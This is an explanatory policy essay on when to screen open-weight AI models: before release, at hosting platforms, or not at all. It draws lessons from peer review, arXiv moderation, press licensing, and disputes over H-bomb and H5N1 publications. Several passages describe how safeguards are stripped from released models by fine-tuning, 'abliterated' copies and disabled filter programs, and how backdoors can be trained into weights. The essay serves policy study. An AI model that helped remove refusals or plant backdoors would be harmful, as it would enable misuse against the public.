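# Screening Open-Weight AI Models Before Release, at Distribution or Not at All

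## What an open-weight release is and where a check can be placed

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model on their own machines and change how it behaves. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, currently publish the most capable open-weight models, and OpenAI and Amazon have published some too. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers its owner controls. Customers send it requests over the internet and receive answers, but never the weights.

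Developers, governments and researchers disagree about how much checking an open-weight model should get. One option is to require a model to pass a check before its weights are released. Another is to leave the checking to the websites and companies that distribute the model afterwards. A third is to publish with no check. Timing matters because nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded.

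### Weights, derivatives and safeguards

A language model consists of large files of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The program converts a user's question into numbers, combines these with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and picks a likely next fragment of text. It repeats this until the answer is complete. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly compare the model's predictions with real text and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training is expensive, but copying the finished files costs very little.

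Models vary widely in size. In late October 2026, the *Models* catalogue of Hugging Face, the largest hosting platform, listed some with about 2 billion weights and one, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 763 billion. Small models can run on a personal device, while others need specialized hardware (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

People often call these models "open source", but most don't meet the stricter definition, which also requires the training code and an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the data recipe. An outsider can therefore run and alter such a model without knowing what data it was trained on, so anyone who wants to check it has to test its behavior.

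People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes, or a hobbyist on one novelist's prose. Other methods include quantization, which shrinks the files by storing each weight with fewer digits, and merging, which combines the weights of two or more models. Any model made by altering a published one is a derivative. Constellation Research, quoting a Hugging Face report from the summer of 2026, gives 151,448 derivatives for Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 82,506 for Google's models.

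Safeguards are the measures developers use to try to make models refuse harmful requests. Some are built into the weights, such as training a model to decline questions about building weapons. Others are separate programs that read each request or answer and block the dangerous ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) observes that anyone who holds the weights can switch off the separate programs, and that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's trained refusals.

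### From the developer to the user

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash illustrates how an open-weight model spreads. DeepSeek trained it and posted the October 2026 version on Hugging Face, where it soon had about 117,000 downloads. A research group at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria then posted a compressed copy that needs less memory, which had 1.38 million downloads. Another account, orcarouter, posted an "abliterated" copy, the hobbyists' term for a model whose weights someone has edited to suppress refusals, which had 27,100. Download counts are a rough guide to the number of users, because one person may request the files several times. Still, DeepSeek's upload accounted for fewer than one in ten downloads of these three versions, and removing it from the site would have left the more popular compressed copy in place.

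Many people use open-weight models without downloading them. Companies load the published weights onto their own processors and charge for each request, much as the owner of a closed model does. These companies need no connection to the developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested two Chinese open-weight models without using either developer's own service. The chain ends with individuals who run a model at home, firms that build one into a product, and those firms' customers, who may not know which model they are using.

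People at the end of this chain can misuse a model without the skill to remove its safeguards, because a more capable team can remove them and repost the model for everyone else. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides potential misusers into four groups, from ordinary users who cannot modify weights to organizations with resources like a developer's. It argues that, for this reason, the interaction between the groups matters more than any one group alone. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models and so has a stake in how others treat them.

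A check could sit at any of the following points.

| Point in the chain | Who could check | What a failed check can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the weights go out | The developer, an outside tester or a government | Delay or stop the release |
| Upload to a hosting platform | The platform | Keep the model off one site, or restrict access there |
| Upload of a derivative | The person who altered the model, or the platform | Stop or restrict that derivative only |
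| Serving the model to customers | The company that runs it | Drop the model, block requests or close accounts |
| Installation | The user or the user's employer | Keep the model off their own machines |

The power to stop a model decreases down the table, while information about how people use it increases. Before release, a developer can withhold every copy but has to guess at future uses. A company serving the model can see real requests, but only from its own customers, and an abuser can move to another company or a private machine.

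### Three policies and what a check looks for

Gatekeeping means that a model must pass a check before anyone publishes its weights. The gatekeeper may be the developer. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai had vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This was gatekeeping because a bad result could have held the weights back. A release is unscreened if no check result could stop or delay it. That includes a release where the developer tests the model but publishes it whatever the result, although the tests still produce useful documentation.

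Downstream filtering covers the checks that hosts, distributors and serving companies make after a model is released. A platform that scans files during upload is a borderline case, since the scan may happen before the public can see the model. It fits better with downstream filtering because an uploader whose model is refused can still post it elsewhere. Different policies can also apply to a model and its derivatives. A developer may screen its original model strictly before release, someone else may post a derivative with no check the next day, and a platform may take that derivative down a week later.

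Much of the disagreement about screening comes from people having different problems in mind. The mildest is poor quality, where a model performs worse than its documentation claims or compression has damaged it. Flaws in a popular base model also spread to the applications built on it, as Tse and colleagues note. Users often discover such faults themselves, so quality can reasonably be checked after publication.

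A separate concern is that a model could have dangerous abilities, such as giving real help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Tse and colleagues argue that testers should measure what a well-resourced attacker could get the model to do by fine-tuning it, as well as how it behaves as published, and compare the result with what existing tools already offer. Such testing takes expertise and computing power, and if testers find a dangerous ability only after publication, it is too late to keep it out of circulation.

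A check for illegal purpose concerns what someone built a model to do. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The original generators were general-purpose models, and the people who altered them often introduced the illegal purpose. A developer checking the original model would have had to anticipate these alterations, whereas a platform can inspect the altered model itself, its description and the examples its uploader posts with it.

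Finally, some file formats for weights can carry malicious code that runs as soon as the user opens the file, so a download can infect a computer even if the model itself is harmless. Automated scanners can search for such code at upload. A backdoor is harder to find because it is harmful behavior trained into the weights that appears only on a certain trigger. Casper and colleagues warn that long supply chains, often crossing several jurisdictions, give more people the chance to insert a backdoor and make it harder to say who is responsible.

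### What a developer gives up on release

A developer can withdraw a faulty version of a closed model, but not the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluation then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. If a similar fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million monthly downloads when Casper and colleagues wrote, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but every existing copy would have kept working.

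The owner of a closed model has three kinds of control that it loses by releasing the weights. It can monitor use, because every request passes through its computers, and trace patterns of abuse to an account. It can patch the model or its filters for all customers at once. It can also revoke access, for one abusive customer or for everyone. Tse and colleagues point out that once weights are published, a fix reaches only the downstream developers who choose to adopt it. AISI describes the loss of these options as permanent.

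The contrast between open and closed models is less sharp in practice. Some closed-model companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, and Tse and colleagues note that this can also override safeguards. According to Casper and colleagues, withdrawing an open-weight model from the main platforms makes it much harder to get, even though this does not remove existing copies. The largest models also need expensive hardware, which for now prevents many people from misusing them. AISI counts permanence among the benefits of open weights, because it gives users a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue.

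Because a release can't be undone, the two errors a screen can make are not equally serious. After a false block, the developer can still publish the harmless model later, but the developer has no equivalent remedy for a missed harm, where the screen lets a dangerous model through. This is a good reason to do some checking early. It doesn't determine how strict the check should be, because if nearly all models are harmless, a strict check will mostly delay harmless ones.

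### How many models there are, and how far they trail

Hugging Face's catalogue listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. Qwen derivatives alone grew by roughly 180 to 210 repositories a day during the first seven months of the year, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research. If each review took one person a full day, around 200 people would have to work every day to keep up with that family. Any check that applies to all uploads therefore has to be mostly automatic.

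But very few of these models are near the limit of what AI can do. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of the open models its editors consider important, held 817 entries in September 2026. Tse and colleagues confine their framework to models whose abilities in risky domains approach or match the current frontier. Testing that group thoroughly for dangerous abilities is much more manageable than testing the whole catalogue.

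How close the best open-weight models are to the frontier depends on what is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares general ability using an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis built to compare models over time. For each open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights were released. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on December 3, and its lag had grown to 93 days only because time had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the lag behind the true frontier longer.

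The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI keeps an index that combines scores from cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model on the index in October was GLM-5.3, with 160 points. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 162 in April, which puts the open model six to seven months behind. By then the leading closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, and the comparison predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

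AISI ran its own tests instead of combining published scores. It gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, and had them attack simulated computer networks, one of which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four months before it. On the simulated networks, it matched a closed model released just under seven months before it, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than short tasks. The resulting estimate that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months applies only to cyber ability, and it may be slightly too high because the testers did not try to get the most out of the open models.

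It is unclear whether the gap is closing overall. AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests open models have gained ground. On general ability, however, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The choice of tests may also make open models look closer than they are. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones, possibly because developers can train toward public questions, deliberately or not.

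AISI treats the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models may repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. A check before release could lengthen that time somewhat. If one had held back Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights for 30 days, the lag at release would have been 94 days instead of 64, provided no other developer published an equally capable model in the meantime.

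## How publishing has screened for quality: peer review, preprints and filtering after publication

Academic publishers have long had to choose between checking work before it appears and letting readers sort it afterwards. Journals ask experts to judge papers before publishing them. Preprint servers, which post papers that no journal has yet accepted, check each one briefly first. Most of the web publishes immediately and relies on search engines, reviewers and readers to identify what is good. Researchers have measured how often some of these systems make mistakes, which gives a rough idea of what a quality check on AI models could achieve.

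The psychologist Kurt Lewin introduced the idea of a gatekeeper in the 1940s, while studying how food reaches a family's table. Food moves through channels such as the shop or the garden, and at certain points someone decides whether it goes further. Lewin noticed that the pressures change once food passes such a gate. A high price discourages a shopper from buying meat, but after the purchase it gives the family a reason not to waste it. The cost of training an AI model probably has a similar effect. It is a reason to hesitate before starting a project and a reason to release the model afterward, so a check just before release comes when the pressure to pass the model is strongest.

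David Manning White applied Lewin's idea to news in 1950 by asking a newspaper editor to explain a week of decisions about wire stories. The editor turned down about nine in ten, often for personal reasons. Pamela Shoemaker's *Gatekeeping* (1991) added that newsroom routines, the employer's interests, outside pressure and the wider culture affect what gets through, as well as the editor's taste.

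### Journal peer review

At a journal, an editor reads each submission and rejects some without further review. The editor sends the rest to specialists, usually two or three, who write reports on the paper's methods, evidence and importance. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes, and a revised paper often goes back to the same reviewers. Most reviewers work unpaid. They judge the manuscript and rarely see the raw data or repeat the experiment.

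Peer reviewers who see only the manuscript are limited in what they can catch. In May 2020 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a study of about 96,000 hospital patients that linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths from COVID-19. Its reviewers had seen only the manuscript. The World Health Organization paused its own trial of the drug within days. Outside researchers then noticed implausible numbers, the company that had supplied the data refused to give auditors full access to it, and three of the paper's authors retracted it about two weeks after it appeared.

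Peer review is also slow. *The Publishing Delay in Scholarly Peer-Reviewed Journals* (Björk and Solomon, 2013) sampled 2,700 papers from 135 journals. The average time from submission to publication ranged from 9 months in chemistry to 18 months in business and economics, although part of this was the wait for space in an issue. Editors struggle to find reviewers. Cyberpsychology's *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025* reports that the journal sent 2,113 requests to get 100 submissions reviewed. Of the people it asked, 58% never replied and 29% declined.

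Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which review all their papers in one batch, so the process can be tested. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the program chairs of the NeurIPS conference, had two separate committees judge about 170 of the 1,678 submissions. They report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of those 170.

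In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report a larger version of the experiment from 2021. NeurIPS received 9,122 papers that year and needed more than 9,000 volunteers to review them. The organizers picked a tenth of the papers at random, made a copy of each and gave the copies to different reviewers, who did not know about the experiment. The results cover the 882 papers still under review when authors received their first reports.

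| Outcome | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 99 | 11.2% |
| Both committees rejected | 462 | 52.4% |
| One accepted and one rejected | 203 | 23.0% |
| The authors withdrew the paper | 118 | 13.4% |

The 23% disagreement rate is calculated over all the papers, including hundreds that both committees rejected. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, so a second round of reviewing would have replaced about half the conference program. The reviewers still did better than chance. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers, and two committees choosing that share at random would have disagreed on 35.1% of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773).

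Many of the splits involved borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues allowed for decisions that a committee had marked as close, disagreement fell to 16%. The committees disagreed much more about which papers were best. They chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, with only 3 in common. They also chose 23 and 22 papers for ethics review, again with only 3 in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

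Cortes and Lawrence later checked how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers. Reviewers' scores predicted citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. This is mildly encouraging for screening AI models, which mostly requires identifying the bad ones.

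However, these experiments measured whether reviewers agreed, and two committees can agree and both be wrong. *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (*Science*, 2013) instead tested whether journals would reject a bad paper. The journalist John Bohannon sent versions of a fake study to 304 open-access journals that charge authors a fee. Each version claimed that a chemical from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells, and each had flaws that a competent reviewer should have noticed. By the end, 157 journals had accepted the paper, 98 had rejected it, and the rest were still reviewing it or had not responded. Only 106 journals showed any sign of having reviewed it. Reviewers at 36 of these identified a scientific problem, and 16 of those journals accepted the paper anyway.

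Bohannon's acceptance rate doesn't apply to peer review in general, because he tested no subscription journals and took many of his targets from a list of suspected "predatory" publishers, which print almost anything for a fee. The differences between journals are more informative. Among journals that reached a decision, 82% of those on the predatory list accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those in a directory of supposedly respectable open-access journals. *PLOS ONE*, which also charges a fee, reviewed the paper most rigorously and rejected it. Charging a fee for each accepted paper gives a publisher a reason to be lenient, and a company that AI developers pay to test their models could have the same incentive.

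### Preprint servers

arXiv, which the physicist Paul Ginsparg founded in 1991, is the largest preprint server. It holds nearly 3 million papers, mainly in computing, physics and mathematics, according to Jones (2026). Before a paper appears there, arXiv checks both the person submitting it and the paper itself, but neither check goes deep.

Someone submitting to an arXiv subject area for the first time generally needs an endorsement from an established author in that field. The endorser confirms that the newcomer belongs to the research community and that the paper suits the subject. arXiv does not expect endorsers to read the paper in detail or verify the results.

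Volunteer moderators then check that each paper is in the right category, looks like original research and would interest specialists. arXiv's page for *Volunteer Moderators* describes a typical day as about 10 papers in 10 minutes. If a moderator sees nothing wrong, they do nothing and the paper goes out. Nobody checks whether the results are correct. Once a paper is public, arXiv treats it as part of the permanent record. It can mark a paper as withdrawn, but it considers removing one only if the submitter had no legal right to post it.

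Other servers work in a similar way. Staff at bioRxiv (biology) and medRxiv (medicine) check papers for plagiarism and missing sections before outside scientists or clinicians look them over. medRxiv also asks about ethical approval and funding, and both servers can refuse papers that might endanger public health. SocArXiv (social sciences) rejects papers that appear fraudulent but does not assess research quality, according to its *Moderation Policy* (2025).

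Comparing preprints with the versions that journals later publish can show what these light checks miss. *Tracking Changes Between Preprint Posting and Journal Publication During a Pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) did this for papers from bioRxiv and medRxiv in the first months of COVID-19. The conclusions in the abstract changed in 17.2% of papers about COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others, and most of the changes were in emphasis or detail. This could mean the preprints were already sound, or that peer review does little to improve a paper. The study left out preprints that no journal had published, which probably include the worst ones.

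### Filtering after publication

The writer Clay Shirky described the web's approach as "publish, then filter" in *Here Comes Everybody* (2008), and explained it mostly by cost. Printing was expensive, so publishers had to choose what to print. Once posting online cost almost nothing, people posted far more than any editor could read, so filtering had to happen after publication.

Search engines do some of this sorting by ranking a page higher when many other pages link to it. Customers rate products, and readers recommend articles to each other. On Wikipedia anyone can correct a mistake, and other editors can reverse a bad edit. Journals also filter after publication by issuing corrections and retractions. These methods make people less likely to come across bad material or believe it, but none of them keeps it off the web.

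Filtering after publication can work surprisingly well. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to compare 42 science articles from Wikipedia with their counterparts in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, without telling them which was which. The experts found about four inaccuracies in the average Wikipedia article and about three in the average *Britannica* one. Few people had expected the comparison to be close, though *Britannica* disputed the method.

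Popularity is a less reliable guide. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment in which about 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw no information about other people's choices. The rest, in eight separate groups, saw how often earlier visitors in their own group had downloaded each song. The counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict, because early downloads attracted more. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Download counts for AI models may mislead people in the same way.

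### How AI-written papers strained the filters

arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, attributes part of the increase to AI tools and adds that the September 2026 papers produced almost 9,000 support requests. At a minute each, reading that month's submissions would take about 670 hours, which hundreds of moderators can manage between them. Doubtful papers take much longer. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv's rejection rate has climbed, and that the number of papers held back for a closer look has climbed faster still.

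Doubtful papers have also become harder to recognize. A moderator with only a minute per paper relies on cues such as fluent technical writing and a proper list of references. Singh (2025) argues that AI has made such polish a poor guide to substance. engrXiv, a server for engineering papers, also had trouble with papers that seemed plausible at a glance. Its moderators became stricter and declined roughly half of all submissions, according to engrXiv's *wrap of 2025* (2025). SocArXiv went further and refused most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to reduce its moderators' workload, according to its director (Cohen, 2026).

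arXiv has responded with a series of new rules.

| Date | New rule at arXiv |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Computer science review articles and position papers need prior acceptance by a journal or conference |
| January 2026 | An email address from a university or research institute no longer qualifies a first-time author |
| February 2026 | Papers in other languages need a full English translation |
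| May 2026 | Authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a one-year suspension |
| October 2026 | Each person can submit two papers a month and have three in progress |

arXiv's rule on computer science papers shows what can go wrong when a screen relies on a shortcut. Review articles summarize other people's research and position papers argue for an opinion, so a language model can produce either without running an experiment. 404 Media reported arXiv's complaint that many of the new ones were "little more than annotated bibliographies". *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that such papers must now pass peer review elsewhere first, so moderators no longer have to judge them one by one.

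In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) tested the reasoning behind arXiv's rule on reviews. They used an AI model to separate computer science reviews (including position papers) from other papers, then used detection software to estimate what share of each group AI had written. For 2025, their main estimates were 28.2% of reviews and 18.9% of other papers. arXiv was therefore right that reviews are more likely to be AI-written. But reviews are a small share of all papers, so on these figures the rule reaches only about one in seven AI-written papers. It also delays or blocks the human-written reviews, which were still the majority.

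The burden also varies by field. Reviews and position papers make up 49% of papers in Computers and Society but only 2% in computer vision. The estimates are rough. Before correction, one of the detection methods flagged 13.1% of reviews from 2020 to 2022, when hardly anyone was using AI to write papers. A paper written with AI's help isn't necessarily bad, and arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it.

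The suspension rule avoids most of these false alarms by requiring very strong evidence, such as references to papers that don't exist or a chatbot's remarks left in the text. An author who deletes those traces is much harder to catch. arXiv also uses detection software, but its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that such tools have a "short useful lifetime", because AI models improve and authors adapt.

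The monthly limit rations moderators' time without judging papers, so it treats a productive scientist and a spammer alike. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small group of authors was sending in many poor papers and delaying everyone else's. Avasthi (2026), a scientist, objects that volunteers' working hours now determine how much science can appear, and notes that rejected papers count toward the limit. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that large teams can avoid it by having different members submit. In October, the first month of the limit, arXiv received 42,152 submissions, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, though the number might have been higher without the limit.

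Authors whom arXiv turns away can post their papers elsewhere. After arXiv changed its computer science rules, the Stanford Digital Repository invited Stanford authors to post their review and position papers there.

### What carries over to model weights

For ordinary quality problems, the comparison with publishing works fairly well, because users can drop a disappointing model much as readers can ignore a weak paper. Expert committees would add little to this filtering by users and take a long time. Peer review at NeurIPS took four months in 2021, and a different set of reviewers would have changed about half the list of accepted papers. Four months is nearly twice the 64 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models when its weights came out, so an open-weight model would lose much of its value during a review that long.

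arXiv's recent troubles are a warning for hosting platforms, which receive far more uploads than their staff can examine. Simple rules about who may upload, how often and in what category are cheap to apply. They also stop harmless work, miss much of what they are meant to catch and send some uploaders to other sites.

Testers can run the model itself, and another team can repeat their tests, whereas the reviewers at *The Lancet* could not examine the patient data. Testers should therefore disagree less often about what a model can do. Someone would still have to decide how much danger to accept, and the NeurIPS results suggest that panels would often disagree on close cases.

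The comparison with publishing fails when the concern is harm. Retracting a paper is effective because readers who know that a study's data are unreliable have no reason to act on it. A model, however, is a tool that works whether or not anyone vouches for it.

Ratings and rankings protect readers from bad papers because readers want to avoid bad papers. But a person who wants help with a crime is looking for a model that won't refuse, and download counts and user comments can help them find the one that works best. The people who downloaded the copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with its refusals suppressed presumably saw the missing safeguards as an improvement.

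## How publishing has handled dangerous information

Publishers and governments have also faced writing that is dangerous because it is accurate. Readers' ratings don't help with such writing, so officials have tried to stop or delay its publication. Lawyers call this prior restraint when a law or court imposes it.

### Press licensing in England

England required printers to get a license for most of the seventeenth century. The Star Chamber, a royal court, tightened the rules in 1637. Parliament abolished the court in 1641, and printers then published mostly what they liked until Parliament restored licensing under its own control in 1643.

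The poet John Milton attacked the new licensing order in *Areopagitica* (1644), a pamphlet he published without a license. He argued that licensing would fail because bad ideas also spread in other ways, such as conversation. He also thought that licensers would need better judgment than most authors, and that few people with such judgment would want the tedious job of reading pamphlets. He expected truth to beat falsehood in an open argument. But he accepted that the authorities could destroy a harmful book after publication, and he did not think Catholicism should be tolerated. Parliament continued to require licenses despite his objections.

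The Licensing Act of 1662 continued the system after the monarchy returned. Nobody could print a book until a licenser had approved it and the Stationers' Company, the guild of the London book trade, had entered it in a register. *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) describes how Roger L'Estrange, the Surveyor of the Press, licensed general books and led the hunt for unlicensed ones. Royal messengers with a warrant could search houses, and smiths had to notify the Company before making ironwork for a printing press. L'Estrange doubted that the Company's members would police a trade they profited from.

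The Act lapsed in 1679 and returned in 1685. On April 17, 1695, the House of Commons gave the House of Lords 18 reasons for not renewing it. The Commons complained that the law had "in no-wise answered the End for which it was made", because it set no penalty for seditious books beyond what ordinary law already allowed. The law gave inspectors no deadline for checking imported books, which could rot while the importer waited. It also banned "offensive" books without defining the word, so the meaning depended on who held power. Several other reasons concerned the Company's power to block harmless books and its monopoly on many classical authors.

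The Lords gave way the next day, and the law expired in May. Deazley stresses that the Commons objected mainly to the damage to trade and said little about free speech. The philosopher John Locke, who influenced the Commons' list of objections, did argue for free speech. According to Free Speech History's *1695*, he thought people should be free to print whatever they would say aloud, and should answer for either afterwards if it broke the law. English law roughly followed that approach, and authors still risked prosecution for seditious libel.

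### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work on cryptography, the science of making codes. University researchers then began to publish powerful new methods. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, worried that foreign governments might adopt codes it couldn't break, or notice flaws in the codes it could break.

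*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the early clashes. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting alone, warned an engineering society that papers at its next symposium might violate arms export law. The society went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would defend the presenters legally. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device secret or face a fine and prison. The office withdrew the order within months, after protests.

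*Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) recounts that the Justice Department had privately concluded in 1978 that using export rules to restrain cryptography papers was unconstitutional. A nine-member study group, which included the NSA's general counsel, rejected compulsory review and proposed a voluntary system in which authors would send papers to the NSA when they sent them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, and would explain why as far as it could, but authors would not have to comply. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.

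By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under this system. It saw a security problem in two, and settled both with the authors. Wallerstein thought the arrangement suited a field with a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The agency also understood the subject well, as government reviewers in most fields would not.

Two years later Pierce judged the system a failure, quoting a verdict that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. Both accounts can be right, because the NSA received papers only from authors willing to send them. It feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, and expected the risk to grow as private companies drew more people into the field.

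Many researchers also distrusted the reviewing agency. Davida, a member of the study group, dissented from its report partly because he thought voluntary review could lead to compulsory review. The agency's interests did not always match the public's. In 1980 it objected to research proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA, an encryption method that later protected much of the internet. The National Science Foundation funded both proposals anyway. Wallerstein points out that too much secrecy could harm security, since businesses needed strong encryption to prevent fraud.

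Voluntary schemes sometimes work. Pierce notes that one for the American press in the First World War was largely ineffective because publications outside it printed the information. But in the Second World War, editors generally complied with a narrow code from the Office of Censorship that identified the types of military information to leave out. Being at war presumably helped, but so did knowing exactly what the government wanted left out.

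### The hydrogen bomb article

In early 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. According to a media textbook from Macmillan, the dispute began when the editor sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check the technical parts. The government asked a federal court to stop publication. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on March 9 and a preliminary injunction on March 28. Warren believed no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

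The legal ground was the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids people from disclosing data on atomic weapons if they have reason to believe it will harm the United States or help a foreign nation. The magazine said the information was already public. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, found that some of it was not public and that putting the scattered facts together took skill. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb requires a large industry and expert scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a bomb sooner.

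Warren relied heavily on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article was a mistake that could be corrected later, but wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war. Open-weight releases involve the same imbalance. Warren also thought delay could be valuable even if other countries were bound to get the bomb eventually.

The injunction lasted until September. A Madison newspaper then printed a letter by Charles Hansen that disclosed the main principles, and the government dropped its case the next day, according to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report from the time. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc* notes that *The Progressive* published the article in November. The court had restrained one magazine for about six months, but its order did not apply to others who could work out the same facts. The publicity probably encouraged some of them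 to try. The six-month delay probably made little difference to any country's weapons program, which would take years.

The Federation of American Scientists had told the court that similar disputes might arise over other technologies. Its example was recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different sources.

### Two influenza papers

That dispute came in 2011, when research teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Each team had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass easily from person to person. The results were evidence that a pandemic was possible, and they might also help someone cause one.

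US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein 2025) explains that the board had no legal power to block or change them. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board voted unanimously for redaction in December 2011. It recommended that the journals publish the findings without the details others would need to repeat the experiments. In January 2012 the two lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

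Redaction depended on getting the missing details to the scientists and health officials who needed them, and nobody had a way to do that. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that no agency was willing to take on the job. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting called for full publication. The teams then revised their papers and clarified some of the results.

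The board met again on March 29 and 30 and voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further clarification. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and might help health officials track dangerous strains. They also worried that withholding the information would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would immediately help someone planning harm, and that any health benefits would take longer. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

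The board's members had read the papers, questioned the authors and received a classified briefing, yet they split two to one on whether a paper was dangerous. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained in a letter quoted by CTV News that the board had "kicked the can down the road".

Both sides wanted better rules, and the board warned that managing such risks should start before a manuscript is finished. In 2013, the US health department began reviewing some influenza proposals before funding them. Epstein notes that later federal policies, including the 2024 version, still cover only research the government funds.

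### Software flaws and the cryptography findings of December 2026

Security researchers have a more settled way of handling dangerous information, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and waits before publishing, often for up to 90 days. The maker uses the time to write a patch, a small update that removes the flaw. The deadline pushes companies to fix flaws they might otherwise leave alone. If attackers start using the flaw before then, the researcher may publish early so that users can protect themselves.

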